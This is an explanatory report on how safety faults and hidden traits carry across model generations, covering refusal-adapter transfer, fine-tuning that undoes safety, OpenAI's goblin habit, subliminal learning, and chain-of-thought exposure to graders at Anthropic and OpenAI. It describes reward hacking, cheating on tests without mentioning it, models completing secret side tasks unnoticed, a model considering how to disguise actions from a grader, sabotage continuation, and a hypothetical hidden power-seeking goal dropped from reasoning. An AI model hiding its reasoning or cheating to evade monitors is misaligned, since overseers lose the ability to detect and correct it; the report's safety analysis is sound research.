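Patches also interfere with one another. On Llama 2 7B, a toxicity patch cut the share of prompts with toxic output from 100% to 43%. Training the same patch further to reduce gender bias, with toxicity examples mixed in, brought the share back up to 58%. A third round of training, on refusing harmful requests, raised it to 85%. Averaging separately trained patches left toxicity about where it had been without a patch. A developer who issues several small fixes therefore has to retest the earlier ones after each addition.

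### Steering directions carried between models

Researchers can also change a model's behaviour by adjusting its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. To make refusal more likely, they find a direction associated with refusing and shift the activations along it.

A direction from one model is usually meaningless in another, because the two use different coordinates and often a different number of them. *PRISM* (2026) therefore runs the same harmless prompts through both models and fits a linear map from one set of activations to the other. *Command-V* (Wang, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar map to reuse an old model's adapter, a small trained module that corrects activations, in a new model. For each prompt, it translates the new model's activations into the old model's coordinates, calculates the adapter's correction there, and translates the correction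 back.

Wang and colleagues trained refusal adapters on Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B and copied each to the other model. The maps took about six seconds to calculate on a laptop, once the team had recorded both models' activations on 1,030 general prompts. The test used 2,000 harmful jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) and 221 harmless prompts that resembled them:

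| | No adapter | Own adapter | Copied adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B: harmful prompts that worked | 36.85% | 28.55% | 20.40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B: harmless prompts refused | 1.36% | 2.26% | 4.52% |
| Llama 3.2 3B: harmful prompts that worked | 31.30% | 12.20% | 16.40% |
| Llama 3.2 3B: harmless prompts refused | 3.17% | 8.60% | 14.48% |

The copied adapter protected the larger model better than the model's own adapter did, although the latter had come close, at 21.05%, partway through training. The protection also made both models refuse more harmless prompts. The smaller model's refusals rose from 7 to 32 of the 221 harmless prompts. These prompts were chosen to look suspicious, so the rate on ordinary requests is probably lower.

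Wang and colleagues do not report the models' general capability after copying the refusal adapters. When they copied other behaviours, some models, especially small ones, produced incoherent text. Refusal transferred less well between models with different designs.

Other experiments are more encouraging about side effects. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) swapped safety directions between the 14-billion-weight and 32-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5, which happen to use the same number of coordinates. Both became safer without a significant loss of usefulness, and the smaller model gained more from the larger one's direction than from its own. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) found that a refusal-related direction mapped between two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 worked as well as one taken from the receiving model itself. Each experiment used different sizes of the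 same model generation, though, and successive generations may differ more from each other.

### Later fine-tuning weakens safety training

Fine-tuning can undo safety training even when the base model stays the same. In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, at a cost of about $0.20, was enough to undo much of its safety training. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* reported a similar result for a large open-weight model the same year.

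*LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (2026) reports that harmless data can also remove refusals, much as it undid circuit breaking. The effect depends on which harmless data a customer picks. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites earlier research in which fine-tuning reduced safety when researchers selected harmless examples that resembled harmful ones in the model's internal representations.

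Repairs are often incomplete. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) trained a damaged image-reading model further on harmless examples, and in one sample answer its misalignment score fell only from 95 to 55. *EnchTable* (2025) proposes a reusable repair. It fine-tunes a stand-in model on harmful data, calculates the weight change that would reverse the damage, and merges that change into many customers' models. *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) converts unsafe fine-tuning adapters into safer ones, and found that larger weight changes were associated with a greater loss of usefulness but not with a greater gain in safety.

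This erosion is a problem for the more effective version of weight-difference transfer, in which the developer copies the old difference and then continues training. The extra training raised the scores, but it could also have weakened any refusals that came with the copy. Lin and colleagues trained on mathematics and tested only capability, so their results don't show whether it did. A developer who uses this method has to run the safety tests after the last training step.

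### The remaining costs

Copying mainly lowers R, the cost of retraining for each generation. In the invented three-generation example, the shared design cost 21 in total, with an R of 1. If copying made retraining free for the second and third generations, the total would fall to 19. If the feature instead depended on long reinforcement learning runs and R were 10, copying would lower the total from 48 to 28. There is some evidence that the effects of reinforcement learning can be copied. The Allen Institute built an assistant, Tülu 3.1, from the Llama 3.1 base, partly through reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues added the difference between the two models' weights to the Llama 3.0 base, and its GSM8K accuracy rose from 55.6% to 85.8%.

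The cost of retesting, E, stays the same. The developer still has to measure how often the new model refuses harmful and harmless requests, and what capability it has lost. Refusal rates shift between a company's own releases. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that updated GPT and Claude models refused substantially less often than their predecessors, while a newer Qwen model refused more often.

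Copying a weight difference also copies its faults. If the old post-training taught a model to refuse harmless medical questions, or left it open to a particular jailbreak, the new model may well start with the same problem. Training data written by older models can also pass on faults, but when a weight difference is added, nobody selects or reviews new examples.

Repairs can also be cheaper. If all three models in the invented example contain the same faulty difference, the developer can retrain one of them, calculate a corrected difference and add it to the other two base models. That costs 7 (1 for retraining and 6 for retesting), compared with 9 for repairing each model separately. But someone has to notice the fault first, and tests that didn't detect it in the old model probably won't detect it in the new one.

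## Traits passed on through model-generated training data

Developers often have one model write training examples for another. The examples remain useful after the developer replaces the model that wrote them, but they can pass on its habits. Some habits are visible in the text, such as an overused word, and developers can find them by searching. In some laboratory experiments, however, a model picked up a preference from examples that contained no mention of it.

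### The goblin habit at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a visible habit through several model versions. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked the team to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't look especially alarming at the time.

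The words became more common again with GPT-5.4. OpenAI now found that they were concentrated among users who had selected "Nerdy", an optional personality whose system prompt called for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". By these figures, the word was about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest. But a third of the mentions came from other responses, so the Nerdy system prompt could not be the only cause.

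OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it gave higher scores to the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

OpenAI applied that reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in samples with and without the prompt. For example, if the rate had tripled from 30 to 90 per thousand responses with the prompt, it would also have roughly tripled without it, perhaps from 0.4 to 1.2. The rate without the prompt is tiny, but it applies to almost all of ChatGPT's traffic.

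### From a reward to fine-tuning data

OpenAI describes a feedback loop with five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded examples contain a distinctive word.
3. The word appears more often in rollouts, the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning.
4. The developer uses some of those rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT).
5. The model trained on these examples produces the word even more readily.

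The loop can then start again with the behaviour already more common. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that appears in the model's attempts. If fine-tuning raises the share of attempts that mention a goblin from one in 1,000 to one in 100, the faulty reward has ten times as many chances to reinforce it.

Step 4 spreads the habit to later versions because a developer can train any number of models on the same file of examples, while a reward affects only the model being trained with it. When OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin", as well as an excess of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate, so a filter that deleted every example mentioning a listed creature would also have removed good examples.

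OpenAI has better evidence for the faulty reward than for the later steps. It found the words in the fine-tuning data but does not report comparing a model trained with those examples to one trained without them.

A laboratory study supports the idea that a habit trained under one system prompt can appear under others. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained two small open-weight models to mention goblins under one system prompt, then tested them under others. They repeated the experiment with flattery, shorter reasoning and cheating on coding tests. They used 15 training prompts for each behaviour and fine-tuned a separate copy of each model for each prompt, producing 120 fine-tuned models.

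Habits learned under prompts close to the model's default state, such as "You are a helpful assistant", tended to spread widely, while habits learned under more distant prompts tended not to spread. The researchers measured this distance before training by how much each prompt changed the model's internal activations from the default. The correlation between distance and containment was 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other.

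Earlier training also affected how far a habit spread. When Zhao and colleagues first trained a model to mention goblins under the default prompt and then trained the same habit under other prompts, the gap between the training prompt and the rest shrank from 63.5 percentage points to 4.8. Much of this is unsurprising, since the first stage had already taught the model to use the word everywhere. But the gap also shrank when the first stage taught a different behaviour. Habits that stayed within one persona in one version of a model may therefore spread beyond it in the next, after the developer has added more general training.

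### Repairs and overlapping schedules

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, after launching GPT-5.4, and creature words became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking. For future training, OpenAI removed the faulty reward and filtered out examples with creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. The model never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did.

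Employees noticed GPT-5.5 mentioning goblins as soon as they began testing it in Codex, and OpenAI added a prompt instruction against mentioning them. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes a post that the business professor Ethan Mollick wrote the day before OpenAI published its explanation. He reasoned that companies usually keep system prompts as short as possible, so without the instruction the model would probably mention goblins a lot.

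The instruction needs no retraining (R in the cost formula) and raises the running cost (r·I) very slightly, because it adds a few words to each request. That was clearly worth it to fix a verbal tic. But the fix is weak because the habit is still in the weights, and OpenAI even published a command that lets Codex users remove the instruction.

GPT-5.5 missed the full repair because developers start work on one version before they have finished learning about the last. Suppose a company starts a new version every two months and needs six months to train and test each one:

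| Version | Training starts | Release |
|---|---|---|
| A | Month 0 | Month 6 |
| B | Month 2 | Month 8 |
| C | Month 4 | Month 10 |
| D | Month 6 | Month 12 |
| E | Month 8 | Month 14 |

In a hypothetical example, users report a fault in version A on the day of its release, when B and C are already in training. If the engineers find the cause at once, D can start with clean data. If they need three months, D and E will have started too, and four later versions will have the fault instead of two. If refitting and retesting cost 3 units per version, the total for these later versions rises from 6 units to 12.

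Faster diagnosis saves money even when the fix is simple. OpenAI first measured the increase in November and retired the personality four months later. The company says the investigation produced new tools for auditing model behaviour, which may shorten the next one.

An overlap doesn't always force a version to keep the fault. If the fault is in the SFT data and the new version is still in pretraining, engineers can clean the data before the model trains on it. If fine-tuning has finished, they have to repeat it, add a corrective stage or rely on the prompt. OpenAI doesn't say which stage GPT-5.5 had reached.

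### What goblins can tell us about harmful traits

The goblin habit was at worst annoying, but it shows that a reward meant for 2.5% of responses can change a model's behaviour elsewhere, and that removing the feature doesn't remove the habit from models already in training. A harmful habit could spread through the same loop. The goblins were unusually easy to find because people notice the word and a program can search for it. No single word identifies a tendency to flatter users or to claim that untested code works. The loop might also pass on chains of thought that a grader had made less informative.

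A dangerous habit might not spread as far as the goblin habit did. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and test whether they do, whereas nobody at OpenAI was training against goblins before the investigation. Such training might stop a harmful habit at step 3 or only hide it, and the goblin case can't show which.

The experiments by Zhao and colleagues come closer to harmful behaviour. In their reinforcement learning tests, models cheated in 42–55% of cases. When the researchers added a penalty for changing how the model responded under a reference prompt, cheating fell to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tested, and the model still became more accurate at its tasks. Developers have to apply this penalty during training, so it can't repair a finished model.

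A prompt instruction would work much less well against a harmful trait than it did against goblins. Zhao and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to accept harmful requests, and it accepted all of them. With a system prompt telling it to refuse, it still accepted 26.2%. The original model had accepted none, with or without that prompt.

### Subliminal learning

OpenAI could filter for "goblin" because the habit was visible in the training text. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), which later appeared in *Nature*, Cloud, Le and colleagues described a kind of inheritance that such a filter would miss. The basic experiment has four steps:

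1. The researchers give a model a system prompt such as "You love cats". This model is the teacher.
2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a second copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student never sees the prompt about cats.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

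The student often names the teacher's favourite. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that this also happens when the training data is computer code or chains of thought instead of numbers, and when the teacher acquired its preference through fine-tuning instead of a special prompt. Cloud and colleagues found that misaligned behaviour could also be transmitted, which is the main reason for concern.

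In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on open-weight models, training each student on 10,000 lists of numbers. They then asked 50 questions 100 times each. The share of answers from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that contained "wolf" rose from 8.9% before training to as much as 50.4% after training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves.

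That figure depends heavily on the system prompt. The table shows how often students said "wolf", in percent, at the training setting that worked best for each matching pair of prompts:

| Prompt during training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4 | 12.9 | 19.9 |
| No prompt | 1.6 | 19.9 | 18.0 |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.9 | 13.0 | 97.9 |

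A student model trained under the ChatGPT prompt mentioned wolves very often when tested under that prompt, but almost never under the Qwen prompt. A developer who tested only under the Qwen prompt would conclude that the student had inherited nothing.

Hidden traits usually don't transfer when the teacher and student models start from different weights. A list of numbers that makes one Qwen model prefer cats has little effect on an unrelated model's preferences. To pass on hidden traits through training data, models therefore need a common origin, which versions built on a shared base model have.

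### The theorem on a single training step

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about why a common origin matters. A teacher model and a student model start with identical weights, and the teacher takes one small training step on a task such as recognising handwritten digits. The student then takes one small step towards matching the teacher's outputs, on inputs that may have nothing to do with digits. To a close approximation, the student's step can't make it worse at the teacher's task, and it will normally make it slightly better.

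The argument is short. Let t be the change in the teacher's weights, and let J record how strongly each weight affects each output on the student's inputs. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about Jt. With a learning rate of a, the student's step towards those outputs is

s = a·JᵀJt

The overlap between the two changes is

t·s = a·|Jt|²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change. Moving along t reduced the teacher's error on its task, so any overlap with t reduces the student's error on that task too. The overlap is zero only if the teacher's change has no effect on the outputs the student copies.

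In a simple example, the teacher and student each have two weights that start at 0, and the teacher's training changes its weights by +0.1 and −0.2. On an unrelated input, the output is three times the first weight plus the second, so the teacher now gives 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 and the student gives 0. One training step toward the teacher's output, with a learning rate of 0.1, changes the student's weights by +0.03 and +0.01. The student's second weight moves in the opposite direction to the teacher's, but the overlap between the two sets of changes is still positive, at (0.1 × 0.03) + (−0.2 × 0.01) = 0.001.

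If the student instead starts with weights of 0.1 and 0.2, its output is 0.5. Lowering that output to match the teacher's 0.1 changes its weights by −0.12 and −0.04, and the overlap is −0.004. The student is now correcting for the difference in starting points, and this correction is much larger than the effect of what the teacher learned.

The theorem assumes more than identical starting weights. The teacher's change must be small enough that its outputs change almost in proportion. The student must copy the teacher's outputs directly, and it takes only one small training step, while real training takes thousands. The theorem doesn't specify how large the improvement will be. It also doesn't directly cover the cat experiment, because a system prompt changes the teacher's behaviour without changing its weights.

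In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) work through the algebra for a network with two separate sets of outputs, then extend it to many training steps. The guarantee no longer holds over many steps, because the weights drift and the training examples interfere with one another, but they argue that part of the pull towards the teacher's task remains.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested this kind of transfer on a small digit-recognition network with ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. They trained a teacher network on the digits, then trained a student network to copy the teacher's three extra outputs using only random noise as input. The student then recognised 55.3% of digits on average over 100 runs, compared with about 10% for guessing.

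The student's training steps overlapped 78% of the time with the direction that improves digit recognition, but the average overlap was tiny. When Kitkana and Arora removed the overlapping part from every step, digit accuracy fell to 10.1%, while the student still copied the three outputs equally well. So a very slight bias, repeated over many steps, was enough to teach the task. Removing it required labelled digits, so a developer would have to know which trait to block and have data that measured it.

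Liminal training, a proposed defence, keeps the student close to its original behaviour early on and then gradually relaxes the constraint. It lowered accuracy only to 49.0%.

Moving the teacher further from the starting weights eventually weakens the transfer. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) studied ordinary and quantum networks and found that the student's accuracy first rose and then fell as the teacher's weights changed more. They also tested a more realistic setup, in which the teacher had a planted fault in one image task and the student copied its answers on another. Two ordinary image-recognition networks passed on essentially none of the fault, while a narrow, simpler network passed on about 41% of it.

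### How numbers carry a preference

A prompt about cats slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Schrodi and colleagues traced the effect to divergence tokens, the rare places where teachers with different preferences would choose different next tokens. Ignoring those tokens during training mostly removed the transfer. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) measured how strongly each token favoured a teacher with the trait over a neutral one. Five tokens per example accounted for about 67% of the difference when the trait was a preference for owls, and 71% when it was a tendency to give malicious responses.

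This locates the signal but doesn't explain how a few unusual numbers produce a preference for owls. Blank and colleagues found that the teacher's prompt acts much like a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's activations. Fine-tuning on the teacher's output gives the student a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the lists, the students inherited almost none of the trait. Resetting the corresponding direction in a trained student removed more than half of the trait.

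The researchers think shared weights matter because the vector both makes the model talk about cats and slightly shifts unrelated choices, such as the next number, in ways that depend on the details of that model's weights. The filter removes the talk about cats but leaves these shifts in the data. A copy of the same model can reproduce the shifts by learning the vector, which also makes it talk about cats. In a different model, the same shifts correspond to something else.

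Blank and colleagues tested whether a model's own vector for a trait helped it predict text from another model with the same trait. Between Olmo 3 and Qwen, the vectors often didn't help, and Olmo's vectors made Olmo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers. Between Olmo 3's Instruct and Think models, which come from the same family, the vectors helped in every case. The test measured prediction and did not train one model on the other's output, but it suggests that separate post-training may not be enough to break the link between two models.

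*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) gives a related account, in which the teacher turns preferences into numbers through an almost random mapping, and only a student with the same mapping can recover the preferences. This would also explain why shuffling the numbers destroys the signal.

### How robust the effect is

Most of these experiments used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that reduces the compute needed by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small add-on. The size of the add-on is called its rank. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, while a preference for dolphins never transferred. The effect disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights, and Blank and colleagues found the same on three models.

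If that holds for larger models, a developer that fine-tunes all the weights of each new version faces less risk. But Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results by fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose which method that service uses. The open-weight models in the later studies had only four to eight billion weights.

Other details are still in dispute. Blank and colleagues saw transfer in Llama 3.1, but Nief and colleagues didn't. Blank and colleagues also found that transfer in language models required an adaptive optimiser, a training method that scales the step for each weight separately. They could not reproduce the transfer another group had reported with a simpler optimiser.

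The effect also occurs outside number lists. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found some transfer in all eight new fine-tuning tasks. Transfer varied even within a task. In summarisation, a preference for whales transferred nearly 100% of the time, but a preference for giraffes never did. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), which tested preferences for 30 colours, found that a teacher's trait can also make related traits more likely in the student. A test for the teacher's exact trait may therefore miss part of what the student has learned.

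### The cost of avoiding inherited traits

A content filter is the simplest defence. It would have caught most of the goblins but none of the number lists in the subliminal learning experiments, because those had already been filtered. Finding the divergence tokens is harder, because a developer has to compare a teacher that has the trait with one that doesn't, and so must suspect a particular trait in advance. Shuffling works for random numbers but would ruin a computer program. Having another model paraphrase the examples may remove the signal, but it means rewriting the dataset and adds the second model's habits.

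A developer can also take the examples from a teacher whose base model differs from the student's. On present evidence, this prevents most subliminal transfer. It doesn't prevent the transfer of visible habits, such as using the word "goblin", because any student can learn those from the text itself.

Generating training data with a model built on a different base gives up much of the savings expected from shared infrastructure. The developer's own latest model is often the most convenient teacher because it already follows the company's safety policies and writes in the style the company wants. A competitor's model has neither advantage, and its owner may forbid using it to generate training data. An older in-house model with a different base may be less capable, and training a new base only to write examples would be wasteful.

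A developer who replaces the student's base model gets the same protection at no extra cost, because old examples written by a model on the previous base should carry few hidden traits, though they still carry visible ones. The risk is greatest when a company releases several versions on one base and uses each to write training data for the next, which is also when sharing infrastructure saves the most.

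The alternative is to accept some risk and spend more on retesting (E). New tools may help with traits that nobody thought to test for. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* proposes a way to find hidden traits in a dataset, and *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* infers them from changes in the student's weights, without the data. Both are research methods, and the experiments they build on mostly involve simple preferences that the researchers planted.

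The effect has been fragile, so paying for an unrelated teacher model looks hard to justify for routine training data. A cheaper precaution is to record which model wrote each example. If a teacher later turns out to have a harmful trait, the developer can remove everything it wrote, including examples that look clean, and identify which later versions trained on its output.

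## Chains of thought graded by mistake at Anthropic and OpenAI

A shared training pipeline can pass a fault to several models even if none of them learns from another's text. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that graders had seen released models' chains of thought during reinforcement learning, which both companies try to prevent. As with the goblin habit, fixing the source of the fault doesn't undo what existing models learned from it.

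### Why graders should not see the reasoning

Models often write down what they are about to do, which makes their reasoning useful for catching misbehaviour. In one of OpenAI's experiments, an agent had to complete a partly written program so that it passed automatic tests. OpenAI found that a second model, which monitored the agent's reasoning, actions and final output, was very good at spotting attempts to get around the tests. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) adds that monitoring the reasoning can work far better than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

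A developer might be tempted to penalise bad reasoning during training as well. The trouble is that a model can avoid the penalty in two ways: it can stop misbehaving, or it can stop writing about it. Suppose a grader gives 10 points when a program passes its tests and deducts 5 if it sees a plan to cheat. An honest attempt passes 40% of the time. The average scores are then:

| Behaviour | Grader sees only the result | Grader also sees the reasoning |
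|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 4 | 4 |
| Cheating with a written plan | 10 | 5 |
| Cheating without a written plan | 10 | 10 |

If the grader sees only the result, training rewards cheating but gives the model no reason to hide it. A monitor can still find the cheating, and engineers can then repair the tests. If the grader also sees the reasoning, a model scores highest by cheating without mentioning it. Raising the penalty to 8 would lower the score for open cheating to 2 points, below the score for honesty, but silent cheating would still score 10.

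Some reasoning is hard to hide because the model must write it out to solve the problem. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, think grading the chain of thought mostly affects reasoning that a model could do without writing it down. Deciding to cheat on a test can take very little reasoning, so it may be among the first things to disappear from the chain of thought.

### The error in Anthropic's reward code

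Anthropic described its error in April 2026, when it released Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a technical fault gave the reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of RL episodes (single attempts at a task). The fault occurred only in three kinds of task: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of STEM problems. It also affected the training of the earlier models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

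Giving a grader access to a model's reasoning doesn't always put training pressure on that reasoning. Reward code that only checks whether a spreadsheet has the right total gives the same score whatever the model wrote beforehand. But Anthropic says that preference models, which score the quality of responses, also received the reasoning in some cases. A preference model could easily give a lower score to an attempt in which the model wrote that it intended to cut a corner.

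Anthropic also mentions a deliberate exception to its rule against training on the reasoning. Some of its fine-tuning data came from earlier models' transcripts, and the filters that selected those transcripts had access to the chain of thought. Such filters can select for clean-looking reasoning even though no grader scores it.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a separate error that exposed the reasoning to graders in fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training. Graders had also seen the reasoning of an older model, Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to prevent this. Redwood argues that after finding the small Opus 4.6 error, Anthropic should have changed its process at least enough to prevent another exposure of the same kind.

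### Signs of damage in Mythos Preview

In April, Anthropic said it did not know whether the fault had significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. Its tests gave mixed evidence. In one, researchers replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model did just as well, which suggests it was not hiding information in its choice of words. But the test can't detect thoughts the model never wrote down, which are the main danger when a grader sees the reasoning.

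SHADE-Arena, which is closer to that danger, gives a model a secret side task and measures how often the model completes it without a monitor noticing. Among attempts with long chains of thought, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic called this a modest but notable improvement in the model's ability to control what it writes. On a similar internal test, Mythos Preview did slightly better or slightly worse than Opus, depending on the setting.

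Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that, in a small number of training episodes, researchers found signs in the model's internal activations that it was considering how a grader would score its work. In one case it was considering how to disguise certain actions so that the grader wouldn't notice them, and none of these considerations appeared in its written reasoning.

Other tests had each model continue a transcript in which it had already begun to undermine a research project. The forum post *excerpts and notes on mythos model card* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6 and 4% for Sonnet 4.6. When it did continue, its outputs contradicted its reasoning much more often than theirs did.

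None of these results shows that the grading error was responsible. Mythos Preview is much more capable than the Opus and Sonnet models, and a more capable model may be better at keeping secrets however its developer trained it. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 had the same error in their training, so they are poor controls. To separate the two possible causes, Anthropic would need a version of Mythos Preview trained without the error.

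Anthropic seems to have become more worried since then. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, his review of the company's August 2026 Risk Report, that Anthropic now believes the exposure substantially damaged the monitorability of Mythos Preview, as reflected in SHADE-Arena. He adds that the company found no evidence that unfaithful reasoning had increased.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood doubts that the accidents explain most of the problem. He guesses that Claude models write down much less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, largely because of Anthropic's ordinary training. Claude models sometimes reason in the answer itself, which graders are supposed to score, and what they learn there may carry over to the chain of thought. If he is right, fixing the reward code would restore only part of the lost ability to monitor the models' reasoning.

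### OpenAI's scan and its tests for damage

When Redwood criticised Anthropic, it praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free from this kind of pressure. OpenAI then built a system that automatically detects when training exposes the chain of thought to a grader. It scanned earlier training runs and found that graders had seen the reasoning in some of them too.

OpenAI showed Redwood a draft of its findings, and Redwood published its assessment in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories (full records of the model's attempts), though it is unclear whether this covers all reinforcement learning or only one part.

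OpenAI first tested whether seeing the chain of thought had changed the scores by comparing graders that could see it with graders that could not. They agreed about as often as two graders that saw no reasoning but had slightly different prompts. Access to the reasoning therefore had no effect that OpenAI could easily measure.

OpenAI also checked whether the models had become harder to monitor. Their monitorability scores, which come from a suite of OpenAI's tests, stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI then repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and again found no effect on the score. It did not repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

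The rerun is the best evidence in the investigation because it compares two versions of the same model, but it covers the less important model. A monitor is most useful when a model reasons at length, as GPT-5.4 Thinking does. Compute may have been the obstacle to rerunning that model, since reinforcement learning on long chains of thought takes far more of it, as the figures for Olmo 3 showed.

Finally, OpenAI ran experiments in which it deliberately let graders see the reasoning. All but one exposed more samples than the accident had in any released model. OpenAI measured several properties of the reasoning, including how confident it sounded, and found no substantial change.

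### What OpenAI's tests could miss

Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's conclusion. Its reviewer judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about using the affected models. His remaining concern was about effects too rare or too specific for the tests to detect.

The comparison between graders can miss small effects. If two graders with slightly different prompts disagree on 3% of attempts, which the reviewer considers plausible, then letting a grader see the reasoning could change 1% of its scores, and the change would be indistinguishable from ordinary disagreement. The reviewer suggests instead measuring the average difference between the rewards with and without access to the reasoning, divided by the normal spread of rewards.

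Even a 1% effect could matter because the training runs are so large. The reviewer guesses that the whole run might have contained ten trillion tokens, though OpenAI treats the true figure as a commercial secret. If the affected grader saw 1.5% of those tokens and the reasoning changed 1% of its scores, the unwanted pressure would have affected about 1.5 billion tokens. He thinks this may be more reinforcement learning than almost any published study of how quickly monitorability declines has used.

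He also describes a hypothetical case that would fit all of OpenAI's published results. In 0.1% of the trajectories that the affected grader scored, GPT-5.4 Thinking writes that it has a hidden goal of gaining power. The grader lowers the reward in those cases and nowhere else. Over many attempts, the model learns to stop mentioning the goal, while the rest of its reasoning stays the same and so does its monitorability score. This would involve only about 15 trajectories in every million. (The review says 150, but 0.1% of 1.5% is 15 in a million.)

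OpenAI may already have ruled this case out by reading enough trajectories. Its staff told the reviewer that they considered it unlikely but could not share their reasons. The reviewer's tentative personal estimate, not based on any measurement, was a roughly 3% chance that the training had suppressed statements about power-seeking goals or something similarly worrying.

A model changed in this way might still be fairly easy to monitor in use. If it tried to do something harmful that required planning, its reasoning would probably reveal the plan as clearly as before. But its developer would have lost an early sign of bad goals. OpenAI's deliberate experiments don't settle the matter either, because a model might stop mentioning a rare and heavily penalised thought long before its general style of reasoning changed. The reviewer asked OpenAI to repeat the experiments with thoughts of that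 kind.

The investigation is also less reassuring to readers who trust OpenAI less. The company answered Redwood's most important questions by adding information to its post, but some claims still rest on evidence it did not publish. The reviewer says the post would not convince someone who suspected OpenAI of reporting only favourable results.

### Whether the fixes held

At Anthropic, the exposure continued in later models. Mowshowitz quotes the company's August estimates of how many training episodes leaked the chain of thought into the reward calculation:

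| Model | Episodes affected |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

The share fell after Mythos Preview but was ten times as high in Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as in Opus 4.8. Anthropic admitted that it had found more sources of leakage after believing it had removed almost all of them. Mowshowitz treats all the figures as lower bounds and doubts that the problem is fully fixed.

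The August estimate for Mythos Preview is lower than the 8% Anthropic gave in April. The August figures count only episodes that Anthropic trained on, which may explain part of the gap.

Webull, a brokerage, says in a news-feed summary of the Risk Report that new controls are meant to bring the share of exposed episodes below 0.1%. The small error in Opus 4.6 affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, which would have met that target. Redwood thinks the error could still have influenced the model because it came near the end of training. A limit on the total share of exposed episodes would therefore work better with a stricter limit for the last stages.

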